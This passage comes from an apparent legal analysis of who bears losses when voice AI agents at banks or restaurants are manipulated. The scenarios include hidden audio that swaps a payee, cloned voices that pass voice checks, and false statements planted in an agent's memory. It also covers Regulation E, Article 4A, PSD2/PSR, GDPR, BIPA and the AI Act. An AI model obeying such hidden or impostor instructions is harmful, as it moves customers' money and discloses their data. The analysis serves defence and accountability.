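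The customer's protection also depends on the payment network. Regulation E excludes transfers through Fedwire (the Federal Reserve's wire system) and similar networks. The CFPB commentary places telephone-ordered Fedwire payments under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law that also governs most business transfers. A customer who tells the agent to "send $5,000" could therefore have less protection if the agent uses a wire than if it uses the ACH network, which carries ordinary bank payments. However, in January 2025, a federal trial judge allowed New York's case against Citibank to proceed partly on the theory that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act can cover one stage of a consumer's wire transfer. Citibank sought an appeal.

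### Hidden audio changes the customer's request

Suppose the real customer asks to move $5,000 to savings, but a sound hidden in a video playing in her kitchen makes the agent pay the attacker. Regulation E has no specific rule on who initiated such a transfer, and three answers are plausible.

If the attacker initiated the transfer, it was unauthorised and the limits above apply. This reading fits best when the hidden sound is a complete command of its own, such as one spoken in a language the customer doesn't understand.

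If the customer initiated the transfer, the bank carried out her order incorrectly. The CFPB treats an incorrect transfer as an error in its own right, and Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* lists it as one. The bank must then investigate, normally within ten business days, or within 45 days if it provisionally credits her account, and correct any error it finds.

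One could also argue that the bank itself initiated the transfer, because its software produced the tool call. The definition of an unauthorised transfer in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a reprint of the regulation, excludes transfers initiated by the bank or its employee. But under the CFPB commentary, consumers have no liability for erroneous or fraudulent transfers initiated by a bank's employee. The agent isn't an employee, so the commentary applies only by analogy, but it would be odd if a customer lost protection because her bank had replaced a clerk with software.

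All three readings put most or all of the loss on the bank, provided she reports it in time. Her practical problem is evidence, because the bank's records may show a call from her number, a successful voice check and a valid tool call. In a dispute over her liability for an unauthorised transfer, the Act requires the bank to prove that she authorised it, but she may first have to persuade the bank to compare the recording with what the model did.

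A read-back could change who bears the loss. If the agent clearly named the attacker's account and the customer said "yes", the bank would argue that she authorised the payment. Her case is much better if the agent read back "savings" but the tool call contained a different account, because she agreed only to what she heard. A customer is in the weakest position if a fraudster persuaded her to order the payment herself, since Regulation E generally treats that payment as authorised.

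### The account belongs to a business

Regulation E protects consumers, so a company that loses $5,000 usually has to rely on Article 4A. Article 4A covers oral, electronic and written payment orders, so a spoken order to a voice agent can qualify.

The bank starts with the loss if the company did not authorise the order. The bank can shift that loss to the company under section 4A-202 if all of these are true:

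- the bank and the company agreed on a security procedure to verify payment orders;
- the procedure was a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorised orders;
- the bank followed it, acted in good faith and complied with any written restrictions from the company.

A judge decides commercial reasonableness as a question of law, considering facts such as the company's wishes, the usual size and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. If the company refused a reasonable procedure, chose a weaker one, and agreed in writing to be bound by it, the law treats the weaker one as reasonable.

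Two online banking cases show how much these details matter. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), an appeals court found the bank's security procedure commercially unreasonable after thieves took more than $588,000 in a series of withdrawals, some of which the bank later recovered. The bank's system had flagged the payments as unusually risky, but nobody acted on the warnings. The system also asked security questions for almost every payment, which gave malicious software more chances to capture the answers. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the bank won against a company that had lost $440,000 after turning down a system that required two employees to approve each payment.

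A voice check alone would be hard to defend for large payments, because the risk of voice cloning is publicly known and payments can be confirmed on a registered device. It is less clear whether a voice check would be enough for a company that regularly sends small amounts by telephone. The 2022 amendments to the Code, which many states have adopted, add sounds and biometrics to the examples of security devices. A voice check can therefore be part of a security procedure, but that doesn't make it commercially reasonable. Under the same amendments, requiring a payment order to come from a known telephone number is not by itself a security procedure.

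Even when the bank has met all the conditions, section 4A-203 returns the loss to it if the company can prove that the person responsible was not someone it had trusted with payments, and did not get access to its systems or obtain helpful information from a source it controlled. If the fraudster cloned the finance director's voice from the company's own podcast, the bank could argue that the sample came from a source the company controlled. That argument stretches a rule that seems better suited to passwords, but the text doesn't clearly exclude it.

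In the hidden-audio case, the company could rely on section 4A-303, under which it generally doesn't have to pay if the bank executes its order to the wrong beneficiary. The bank could reply that it executed exactly the order it received, because the hidden audio was part of the call. A court would then have to decide whether the company's order consisted only of what its employee said or of all the sound that reached the bank. Counting only the employee's words seems more sensible, since the employee didn't issue the hidden instructions.

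### Refunds in the UK and the EU

EU countries currently apply the 2015 second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), and the UK has similar rules in its Payment Services Regulations 2017. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the authorities. The customer must notify the bank without undue delay once she knows about the payment, and within 13 months at the latest.

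Her share of the loss can reach €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK if the fraudster used a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument. She can bear the whole loss if she was grossly negligent with her security details. Under PSD2, however, she bears nothing if the bank did not require strong customer authentication, which combines two independent factors, unless she acted fraudulently herself. The UK protection applies only where the rules required such authentication. This difference may matter for telephone orders, which regulators have traditionally placed outside the requirement.

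The bank usually has to refund the customer when the caller was an impostor. It probably has to in the hidden-audio case too, because the customer consented to a payment into her savings, not to the one the bank made. When she denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment properly, and that no technical breakdown or other deficiency in its service affected it. An audio model that mistakes one payee for another looks like a deficiency, though this is an interpretation rather than settled law. Larger businesses can agree to give up several of these protections, but the UK rules treat very small businesses much like consumers.

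The UK also protects people whom fraudsters trick into making a payment themselves. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to reimburse consumers for such payments between UK accounts, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This helps a customer who is tricked into telling her bank's agent to pay a scammer. She doesn't need this protection if an impostor calls the bank and makes the payment, because she never authorised it.

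#### The new EU regulation

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of PSD2, but it is not yet law. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the EU's member governments adopted their position in the Council on 29 October 2026, and the European Parliament has an indicative vote scheduled for 14 December. The main rules apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. If it is published between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main refund rules would start between November 2028 and January 2029.

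The best-known change gives consumers a refund when a fraudster impersonates their bank, the reverse of an impostor posing as a customer to the bank's agent. It would help a customer who followed instructions from a fake voice agent that called her. She would have to report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) adds that the bank could refuse if it proved that she had committed fraud or been grossly negligent. The refund right does not cover investment or romance scams.

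A less prominent rule is more relevant to hidden audio. According to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms*, the agreed regulation treats a payment as unauthorised if a fraudster initiates or changes it. A sound that replaces "savings" with the attacker's account arguably changes the payment, which would remove much of the doubt about the existing law. It is unclear whether "changes" covers interference with the customer's spoken request before a payment order exists.

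The regulation also extends a check that compares the payee's name with the account number. The check can catch an agent that combines the right name with the wrong number, but not an attack that replaces both, because the attacker's name will match the attacker's account.

Banks will be able to recover some of their costs from others. If a defective payment results from the payee's bank failing to apply the name check, that bank must compensate the customer's bank. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* says online platforms would sometimes have to reimburse banks too. According to The Paypers, this applies to hosting services that ignored fraudulent content after being notified of it. A video service that kept hosting a recording after being warned of its hidden command might be covered, but a host that knew nothing would have a strong defence. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise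 texts published* reports a link between a provider's failure to monitor transactions and its duty to refund, so a bank that missed an obviously unusual payment may have fewer grounds to refuse a refund.

### Orders placed with an automated agent

In 49 US states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is part of the law that decides whether a restaurant can make a customer pay for 80 pizzas when she wanted 18. New York has its own statute. Payment rules don't decide this question. UETA doesn't govern transfers covered by Article 4A, so it matters mainly for orders, bookings and similar agreements.

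UETA defines an electronic agent as an automated means that acts or responds without review by a person. An individual can form a contract by dealing with such an agent, so the restaurant can't avoid a contract merely because no employee saw the order. The drafters' comments treat the agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results.

Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of an electronic record that resulted from her own error in dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must notify the other party promptly when she discovers the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything she received, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't remove this right by contract.

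This rule may not cover speech, because UETA deals with electronic records, meaning information that someone can retrieve later. Live speech that nobody records doesn't qualify, but the drafters' comments include voicemail and audio recordings, so a recorded call probably does. The order that the agent stores in the restaurant's database is also an electronic record, and the customer could base her claim on it even if the restaurant didn't record the call.

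The word "error" is a bigger obstacle. If she said "eighty" by mistake and the agent gave her no chance to correct it, section 10 fits well. If she said "eighteen" and the agent entered 80, whether on its own or because an attacker's sound changed the number, she made no error, and the ordinary law of contract and mistake applies. If the agent reads the order back and gives her a clear chance to correct it, she loses her claim under this part of section 10.

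Under UETA, an order is attributable to a customer only if it was her act, so a prankster's order in her name isn't attributable to her. The restaurant can use evidence that its security procedure worked to show who placed the order, but successful verification isn't conclusive.

### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decided

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for an automated agent involves a customer who honestly relied on wrong information. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page on the site explained that the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused his claim.

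In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot gave a customer, Moffatt, inaccurate information. The tribunal found that the airline owed him a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and was liable for the loss he suffered by reasonably relying on them. It rejected what it understood as an argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, calling this "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

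The decision carries little formal authority because it came from a small claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind courts, even in British Columbia. Air Canada also provided little evidence for its defence, including on the contract terms it wanted to rely on. Still, it is ordinary law that a company is responsible for information on its own service, and it would be surprising if a court let a company avoid that responsibility by blaming software.

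Moffatt relied on a false statement, which limits the comparison with a manipulated transfer. When an impostor gets a bank's agent to send $5,000 from a customer's account, the customer may never have heard anything, in which case she can't claim misrepresentation. Her claim would come from the payment rules, her account contract or perhaps the bank's failure to protect her.

A person who manipulates an agent for personal gain has a weaker claim than Moffatt. If a caller talks an airline's agent into promising a free ticket by pretending to be a manager, the caller can't claim to have relied reasonably on the promise. Contract law also generally refuses to let someone take advantage of a mistake they knew the other side was making, and a caller who deliberately deceives an agent has that knowledge. Singapore's highest court found no such knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), and upheld cryptocurrency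 trades that automated systems had made at about 250 times the market price. It looked at what the relevant programmer knew when writing the trading program.

*Moffatt* is more relevant when the manipulation harms an honest listener. Suppose an attacker plants a false statement in an agent's memory, and the agent later tells another customer that she can return furniture within a year. She relied on the company's own service, much as Moffatt did. The company could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care against such attacks, and a court would have to decide how much care was reasonable. None of the decisions discussed here involved a manipulated voice agent, so they apply here only by analogy.

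### Does product liability cover the loss?

The revised EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that enter the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of fault. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer, which could matter for an organisation that retrains a model.

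Some of its rules fit manipulation cases well. Security is relevant to whether a product is defective, and a manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the injured person by showing that a third party's act also contributed to the damage. An attack that exploited a weakness in the agent would therefore not automatically excuse the manufacturer.

But the directive doesn't cover the missing $5,000. An individual can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. The directive excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't follow from one of these kinds of damage, and damage to property used only for professional purposes. A customer may have a claim under the directive if a manipulated agent deletes her family photographs, but she needs another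 legal basis to recover her money if it empties her account. A business can't use the directive to recover its own losses.

National laws on contract and negligence still apply. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI, so the rules for those claims still vary by country.

### From the bank to the platform and model developer

Once the bank has refunded its customer, it may try to recover the money from the company that supplied the voice platform. That company may in turn try to recover it from the model's developer. Their contracts usually determine who bears the loss among them, but they can't reduce the customer's rights against the bank. Under Regulation E, an agreement between the bank and the customer can lower her liability but not raise it above the regulation's limits.

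Standard terms for AI services commonly cap the supplier's total liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose the invented bank buys 100,000 minutes a month at GPT-Live-1's rate of five cents. It would pay $60,000 a year for the voice layer, and under such a cap it could recover at most that amount, even if it proved that the supplier was entirely at fault. That is less than 6% of the $1.07 million the bank lost without an authorisation check.

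A supplier's indemnity, a promise to cover the business's losses from certain claims, may not help. These indemnities often concern claims that a model's output infringes copyright, which a wrong transfer doesn't involve. Some contracts also require the business to indemnify the supplier against claims that arise from its use of the service. A bank with enough bargaining power can ask for a higher cap on the supplier's liability for security breaches, but whether that cap applies depends on how the contract defines "breach". If it means unauthorised access to the supplier's systems, the higher cap may not apply to losses caused by an impostor who only talked to the agent.

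The supplier will also dispute what caused the loss. OpenAI's guidance makes the application responsible for permissions and confirmations, so OpenAI could argue that the bank's software should have stopped the payment. That argument is weaker if the supplier promised that its product would verify callers reliably or resist a particular attack. A precise promise with a matching liability cap protects the bank better than a general statement that the product is secure.

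Liability caps can also differ between contracts. If the platform promises the bank up to $500,000 but can recover only $60,000 from the model developer, it must cover the remaining $440,000 itself. A small platform may not have that much money, in which case the bank could not collect the full amount it was promised.

### Insurance

Banks often insure this kind of loss through a crime policy or a financial institution bond, which covers theft and certain frauds. For fraudulent transfers ordered by telephone, the insurer may require the bank to call the customer back if the transfer is above a set amount. Some policy terms also assume that an employee received the instruction. If a voice agent takes the call and skips the callback, the insurer may be able to refuse payment on either ground.

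A claim under computer-fraud insurance can depend on how directly the use of a computer caused the loss. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), an oil company's employees approved about $7 million in payments to criminals after a fraudulent phone call and email. A federal appeals court found that the email was only incidental to the loss and that the computer-fraud clause didn't cover it. A bank whose voice agent made the transfer could argue that its claim is stronger because no employee intervened between the deception and the transfer. The insurer could reply that the impostor didn't hack the computer, since the agent did what its design allowed after an ordinary conversation. The outcome would probably depend on the policy's wording.

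Insurance exclusions for AI add to the uncertainty. In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so they often wouldn't have paid for a missing $5,000 anyway. A broader exclusion in a professional liability or crime policy would matter more. The US insurer W. R. Berkley, for example, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Under that wording, the insurer might refuse a claim because an AI agent had made the tool call, even if the attack exploited a mistake in the bank's ordinary permission software.

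Some insurers sell specialist AI policies, including one that insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering through Armilla in 2025. A policy that pays when a model performs worse than promised may not pay when an impostor deceives a model that is working normally. Before replacing its call staff, a bank therefore needs to check whether the wording of its crime, cyber and professional policies covers the whole sequence of events, from the impostor's call to the refund.

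## What security duties does a deploying organisation have?

Even after the bank refunds the customer and an insurer covers the whole $5,000, a regulator can still ask whether the bank protected her properly. A regulator can sometimes ask this even if the attack moved no money. Most of the bank's duties come from general laws on personal data, biometrics and financial security. The EU's AI Act adds little for an ordinary customer-service agent, but it adds more if the agent also assesses a caller's emotions or creditworthiness.

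### Protecting personal data and reporting a breach

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "appropriate" technical and organisational measures to protect personal data. This duty applies to both controllers and processors, according to the European Data Protection Board's *One Stop Shop case digest* (2024). The bank is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data, and the company that runs its voice platform is normally a processor. The bank therefore can't pass the whole duty to its supplier.

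The UK version of Article 32, *Security of personal data*, makes the required level of security depend on the state of the art, the cost, the kind of processing, and the risk to people. It also lists confidentiality and integrity as things to protect. A voice agent fails to protect confidentiality if it tells an impostor a customer's balance, and fails to protect integrity if a hidden sound makes it change a customer's address. Article 32 also calls for regular testing, so a bank that tested its agent only at launch would struggle to show that it had complied if its supplier later replaced the model.

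The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. This can happen without anyone hacking a computer. If a caller with a cloned voice persuades a bank's agent to read out a customer's balance and change her address, the bank has disclosed one piece of personal data and altered another. An attempt that the agent refuses is normally not a breach.

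Suppose the impostor calls on Friday evening, and a fraud analyst confirms on Monday at 10:00 that the caller was not the customer. The bank then has until Thursday at 10:00 to notify the data protection authority, because the 72-hour limit starts when the bank becomes aware of the breach. It can skip this notice only if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, and there is no minimum number of victims. If the risk to the customer is high, the bank must tell her too. If the impostor changed her address, the bank must not send the letter to the new one.

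### When does a voice become biometric data?

Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data that an organisation uses to identify a person uniquely. A voiceprint qualifies because a bank computes it from a call recording to confirm who is speaking, though an ordinary recording doesn't automatically qualify. The bank usually needs the customer's explicit consent to use a voiceprint, and that consent is valid only if she can refuse and prove her identity another way. In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator ordered the tax authority HMRC to delete about five million voiceprints that its telephone helpline had collected without valid consent.

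This is harder to apply to speech-to-speech models because it is unclear whether the models store voiceprints, a question He and colleagues raised. Whether Article 9 of the GDPR applies probably depends on how the organisation uses the voice. An agent that takes a pizza order without comparing voices seems to fall outside Article 9, while one that recognises a returning caller by her voice and greets her by name falls within it.

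#### Illinois and the capability to identify

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) expressly covers voiceprints. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The voiceprint you didn't mean to create*, an organisation must give written notice, obtain a written release and publish a retention and destruction policy before it collects voiceprints. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A restaurant chain that negligently took voiceprints from 20,000 callers in Illinois could therefore owe $20 million.

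In *Delgado v. Meta*, a Facebook user claimed that Meta had collected her voiceprint when she used audio functions. Meta replied that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her. A federal judge in California refused to end the case before trial, reasoning that "BIPA applies if it could" identify her. The plaintiff had evidence that Meta could link recordings to accounts. The judge also rejected the argument that a voiceprint exists only after formal enrolment, but declined to say when a recording becomes one. The ruling does not find Meta liable, but it gives companies reason to worry if they store calls under customers' names and have software that can tell voices apart.

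The case closest to a customer-service agent concerns McDonald's. IAPP's *Class-action BIPA suit alleges unlawful voice assistant use* describes a claim that voice assistants at the company's Illinois drive-throughs collected biometric information without express consent. National Law Review's *Illinois BIPA Suit Targets AI Note‑Takers* (2026) covers a complaint that the speaker-recognition feature of the meeting assistant Fireflies creates voiceprints, including those of people who never signed up. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* reports on a suit against Google over training data, not live calls. These are all allegations, and none establishes that a speech-to-speech agent creates a voiceprint just by listening.

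Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* against ElevenLabs (May 2026) explains that the law treats voices strictly because a person can't replace her voice the way she can reset a password or have her bank cancel a stolen card.

BIPA exempts financial institutions that are subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy, so an American bank is probably exempt but the restaurant chain is not. For organisations that aren't exempt, some defences raise a consent problem. The voice separator in *Piggybacking on Perception* compares the caller's voice with any second voice on the line, which may belong to someone who hasn't signed a consent form, such as a brother across the room. Comparing two voices without identifying either person may not create a voiceprint, but after *Delgado* a company can't be sure of that.

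### Rules for financial firms

The US Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule covers non-bank financial businesses, such as mortgage brokers, payday lenders and tax preparers. Banks follow similar guidelines from their own regulators. The rule requires a written security programme based on a risk assessment, oversight of suppliers, and an incident response plan. A firm that doesn't monitor its systems continuously must also run a penetration test every year and look for vulnerabilities every six months. Firms with records on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of these requirements.

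The Safeguards Rule also requires multi-factor authentication for anyone who accesses an information system, unless the firm's security head approves an equivalent in writing. It is unclear whether a caller who asks an agent to look something up is "accessing" the system. If so, a voice match and a passphrase would count as two factors, since one is a physical characteristic and the other something the caller knows. But in *AudioTrust*, several models accepted most cloned voices that gave the correct passphrase, so a check that meets the rule's definition could still be weak.

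Firms must notify the Commission within 30 days if someone obtains unencrypted information about at least 500 consumers without authorisation. An impostor who obtains one customer's information in a call would not meet that threshold, but the same call could require notification within 72 hours under the GDPR in Europe.

In October 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) sent an industry letter on AI and cybersecurity to the more than 3,000 firms it regulates, according to Insurance Journal (2024). National Law Review's *NYDFS Tells Companies to Address AI Security Threats* (2024) reports DFS's warning that some forms of multi-factor authentication may be vulnerable to deepfakes. DFS recommends that firms avoid authentication by voice, video or text message and use methods that a deepfake can't imitate, such as digital certificates and physical security keys. By that advice,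 approval in a registered app is better than a code sent by text.

Cozen O'Connor's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Cybersecurity Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the letter adds no requirements to the existing cybersecurity regulation, Part 500. The letter explains how firms should apply that regulation to AI. According to Alston & Bird (2024), the regulator expects firms, among other things, to cover their own and their suppliers' AI in risk assessments, account for AI in incident plans, and train all staff, including the board. Because of the letter, a New York bank can't easily claim that it had no warning about cloned voices.

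### Is a customer-service agent high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk, and ordinary customer service is not among them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, treat that list as exhaustive and classify a system by its intended purpose. The table shows how the Annex and the draft guidelines apply to voice agents.

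| What the agent does | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Tracks orders, changes bookings or makes ordinary payments | Not high-risk |
| Checks a caller's voice against the voiceprint she enrolled | Not high-risk |
| Compares every caller's voice with a database of known fraudsters | High-risk |
| Infers from the voice that a caller is angry | High-risk |
| Evaluates a person's creditworthiness | High-risk |
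| Decides who is eligible for essential public benefits | High-risk |
| Ranks emergency calls by urgency | High-risk |

The third row is an inference from a border-control example. The draft counts a gate as remote biometric identification if it compares a traveller's face with a criminal database as well as her own passport, but not if it uses only the passport. A bank that silently screens callers for known fraudsters seems to be doing something similar to the database search, so this fraud check could bring the agent under the strictest rules. The draft also describes verification narrowly, as a comparison with data on the person's own device or in a database that only she can unlock, which doesn't fit a bank's central store of voiceprints well. Even so, a customer who knowingly takes part in a check of her own identity is unlikely to count as a target of remote identification.

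Emotion recognition is the easiest way for a service agent to become high-risk by accident. Under the Act, inferring from a raised voice that the caller is angry counts as emotion recognition, though merely detecting the raised voice does not. Hogan Lovells report that, under the draft, a provider can't avoid the rule by calling the result an "angry attitude" rather than an emotion. The draft excludes emotions inferred from typed text, because text is not biometric data. A cascade that judges mood only from a transcript might therefore fall outside the rule, while a speech-to-speech model designed to make the same judgement from sound would be high-risk.

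Dividing a system into parts doesn't avoid the high-risk classification if the parts work together towards a high-risk purpose. If the voice agent collects answers and a separate component uses them to score the caller's credit, the draft assesses both as one system. Having an employee approve the result doesn't by itself change the classification. DLA Piper (2026) adds that a supplier that promotes its general-purpose AI for high-risk uses may not be able to avoid the classification by excluding those uses in its terms of service.

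#### Which dates apply?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include all those in the table, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A high-risk agent launched before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but agents intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppliers often replace voice models, and the regulation doesn't specify whether a new model is a significant change.

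Once the duties apply, Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure. It names inputs designed to make a model err, which fits adversarial perturbations. The provider has to build in this protection, while the deploying organisation has to follow the instructions for use, assign competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and report serious incidents. The AI Act imposes none of these duties for an ordinary customer-service agent, so the duty to protect it against hidden audio comes mainly from data-protection and financial rules.

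#### What already applies to ordinary agents

Since 2 August 2026, people have had a right to know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* places the duty to inform them on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a branded agent on a rented model is therefore probably its provider as well as its deployer.

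According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, a spoken statement at the start of a call is enough to disclose that the caller is speaking to an AI, but a generic reference to an "assistant" is not. Disclosure helps honest callers decide how far to trust the agent, but it does not stop impostors, who learn from the first sentence that they are speaking to a model.

A deployer that uses emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it. Providers must mark synthetic speech so that machines can detect it. For systems already on the market before August, they have until 2 December 2026 to do so. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers and deployers must also take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the Omnibus softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

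### What is reasonable once attacks are public?

Published attacks and the DFS letter make it hard to call a manipulated voice agent an unforeseeable accident. But foreseeing a harm doesn't oblige an organisation to buy every possible defence. In US negligence law, a well-known formula from a 1947 judgment treats it as negligent to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, B has to be compared with the reduction in expected loss.

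In the invented bank, checking authorisation outside the model cut the loss caused by 1,000 impostors from about $1.07 million to about $20,000. If the bank makes 100,000 payments to new payees over the same period and each check costs $1, it spends $100,000 to save $1.05 million, so leaving the check out would be hard to defend. If a detector for hidden sounds costs $300,000 a year, it would have to prevent 60 thefts of $5,000 each year to pay for itself. Research has shown that the harm is possible, but P is unknown because nobody has published how often such attacks reach real banks.

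The GDPR requires a similar judgement. The ICO, the UK regulator, tells organisations to weigh the risk against the state of the art and the cost. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove security was inadequate. But the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate, so a bank with no record of its reasoning or tests starts at a disadvantage.

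The bank could answer that it had no accepted standard to follow. None of the rules described here specifies which altered sounds, cloned voices or interruptions a voice agent must withstand, or what failure rate is acceptable. The Omnibus gives late technical standards as a reason for delaying the high-risk duties. Because studies define success differently, a bank could pass one test and fail another. It would be unfair to judge the bank afterwards by whichever test matched the attack.

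Courts have not always accepted the defence that a precaution was not yet standard or required. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although carrying them was not yet standard practice. In 2019, Germany's federal data protection authority fined the telecoms company 1&1 €9.55 million because its call centre gave customer details to callers who knew only a name and a date of birth. In 2020, a court in Bonn agreed that this violated the GDPR, even though there were no binding rules for call-centre authentication, but cut the fine to €900,000.

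The lack of a standard therefore seems more likely to reduce a penalty than to remove the duty. A bank that released a large payment on a voice match alone in late 2026 would have a weak case, since its regulator may have warned against this and better methods are available. A bank that confirmed new payees on a registered device, limited the amounts and tested its agent against published attacks would have a much stronger case, even if an attack using an unfamiliar sound succeeded. Until a standard exists, a bank's best evidence is a dated record of which attacks it tried on which model, what happened in the database, how many genuine callers it turned away, and when it repeated the tests.

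### Which records can reconstruct a disputed call?

After a disputed payment, the bank has to establish what reached the model, what the model did and what the customer approved.

| Record | What it can help to settle |
|---|---|
| Caller's audio as the model received it, and the agent's audio as played, on separate channels with times | Who said what, what was in the background and who interrupted |
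| Model version, instructions and available tools | Whether the bank can test the same system again |
| Transcript, tool calls with all arguments, and the results | Whether the agent's words matched its actions |
| Authentication method, score, threshold and software version | Why the bank accepted the caller |
| Confirmation message, device, time and response | Whether the customer approved this payee and amount |
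| Stored memories and handover notes, with their sources | Where a false assumption came from |

The transcript can't replace the audio, and a heavily compressed recording may not be good enough either, because compression might destroy a perturbation while keeping every word intelligible.

With the original audio and the same model, an investigator can replay the call many times. If the wrong payee appears in 90 of 100 replays, but in none after light filtering that leaves the speech clear, a hidden perturbation is a likely explanation. If it appears in only 3 of the 100, ordinary mishearing is more plausible. This test becomes impossible once the supplier withdraws the model, so the contract should give the bank time to run it. The bank also needs to keep its call records where the agent can't edit them, or a caller might use the agent to alter the evidence as well as the account.

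#### Keeping evidence without keeping every voice

The same recordings create a privacy risk. They may contain account details and the voices of bystanders, and a thief could use the recordings to clone customers' voices. The GDPR lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as it needs them. BIPA requires an organisation to destroy a voiceprint once the purpose for collecting it is fulfilled, or within three years of the person's last interaction with it, whichever comes first.

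Other rules favour keeping records for longer. EU customers can report an unauthorised payment up to 13 months later, so a bank that deletes all audio after 30 days may have no recording to examine. Part 500 requires New York firms to keep, for five years, records that can reconstruct material financial transactions, though those records needn't include audio.

A bank can reduce the conflict by separating the records. It can keep the authentication score from each call without storing a new voiceprint every time. It can also delete the audio of routine enquiries early and keep the audio of calls that moved money or changed a record. With 10,000 calls a day, keeping everything for 13 months would mean about 3.95 million recordings. If 5% of calls moved money or changed a record, the bank would keep about 198,000. However, it would lose the audio of some calls in which an impostor only listened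 to a balance or planted a false memory for later.

When a dispute begins, the bank should suspend deletion of data from the calls involved. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims, so the bank could keep the recording of a fraud even if an impostor posed as the customer and asked the agent to delete it.
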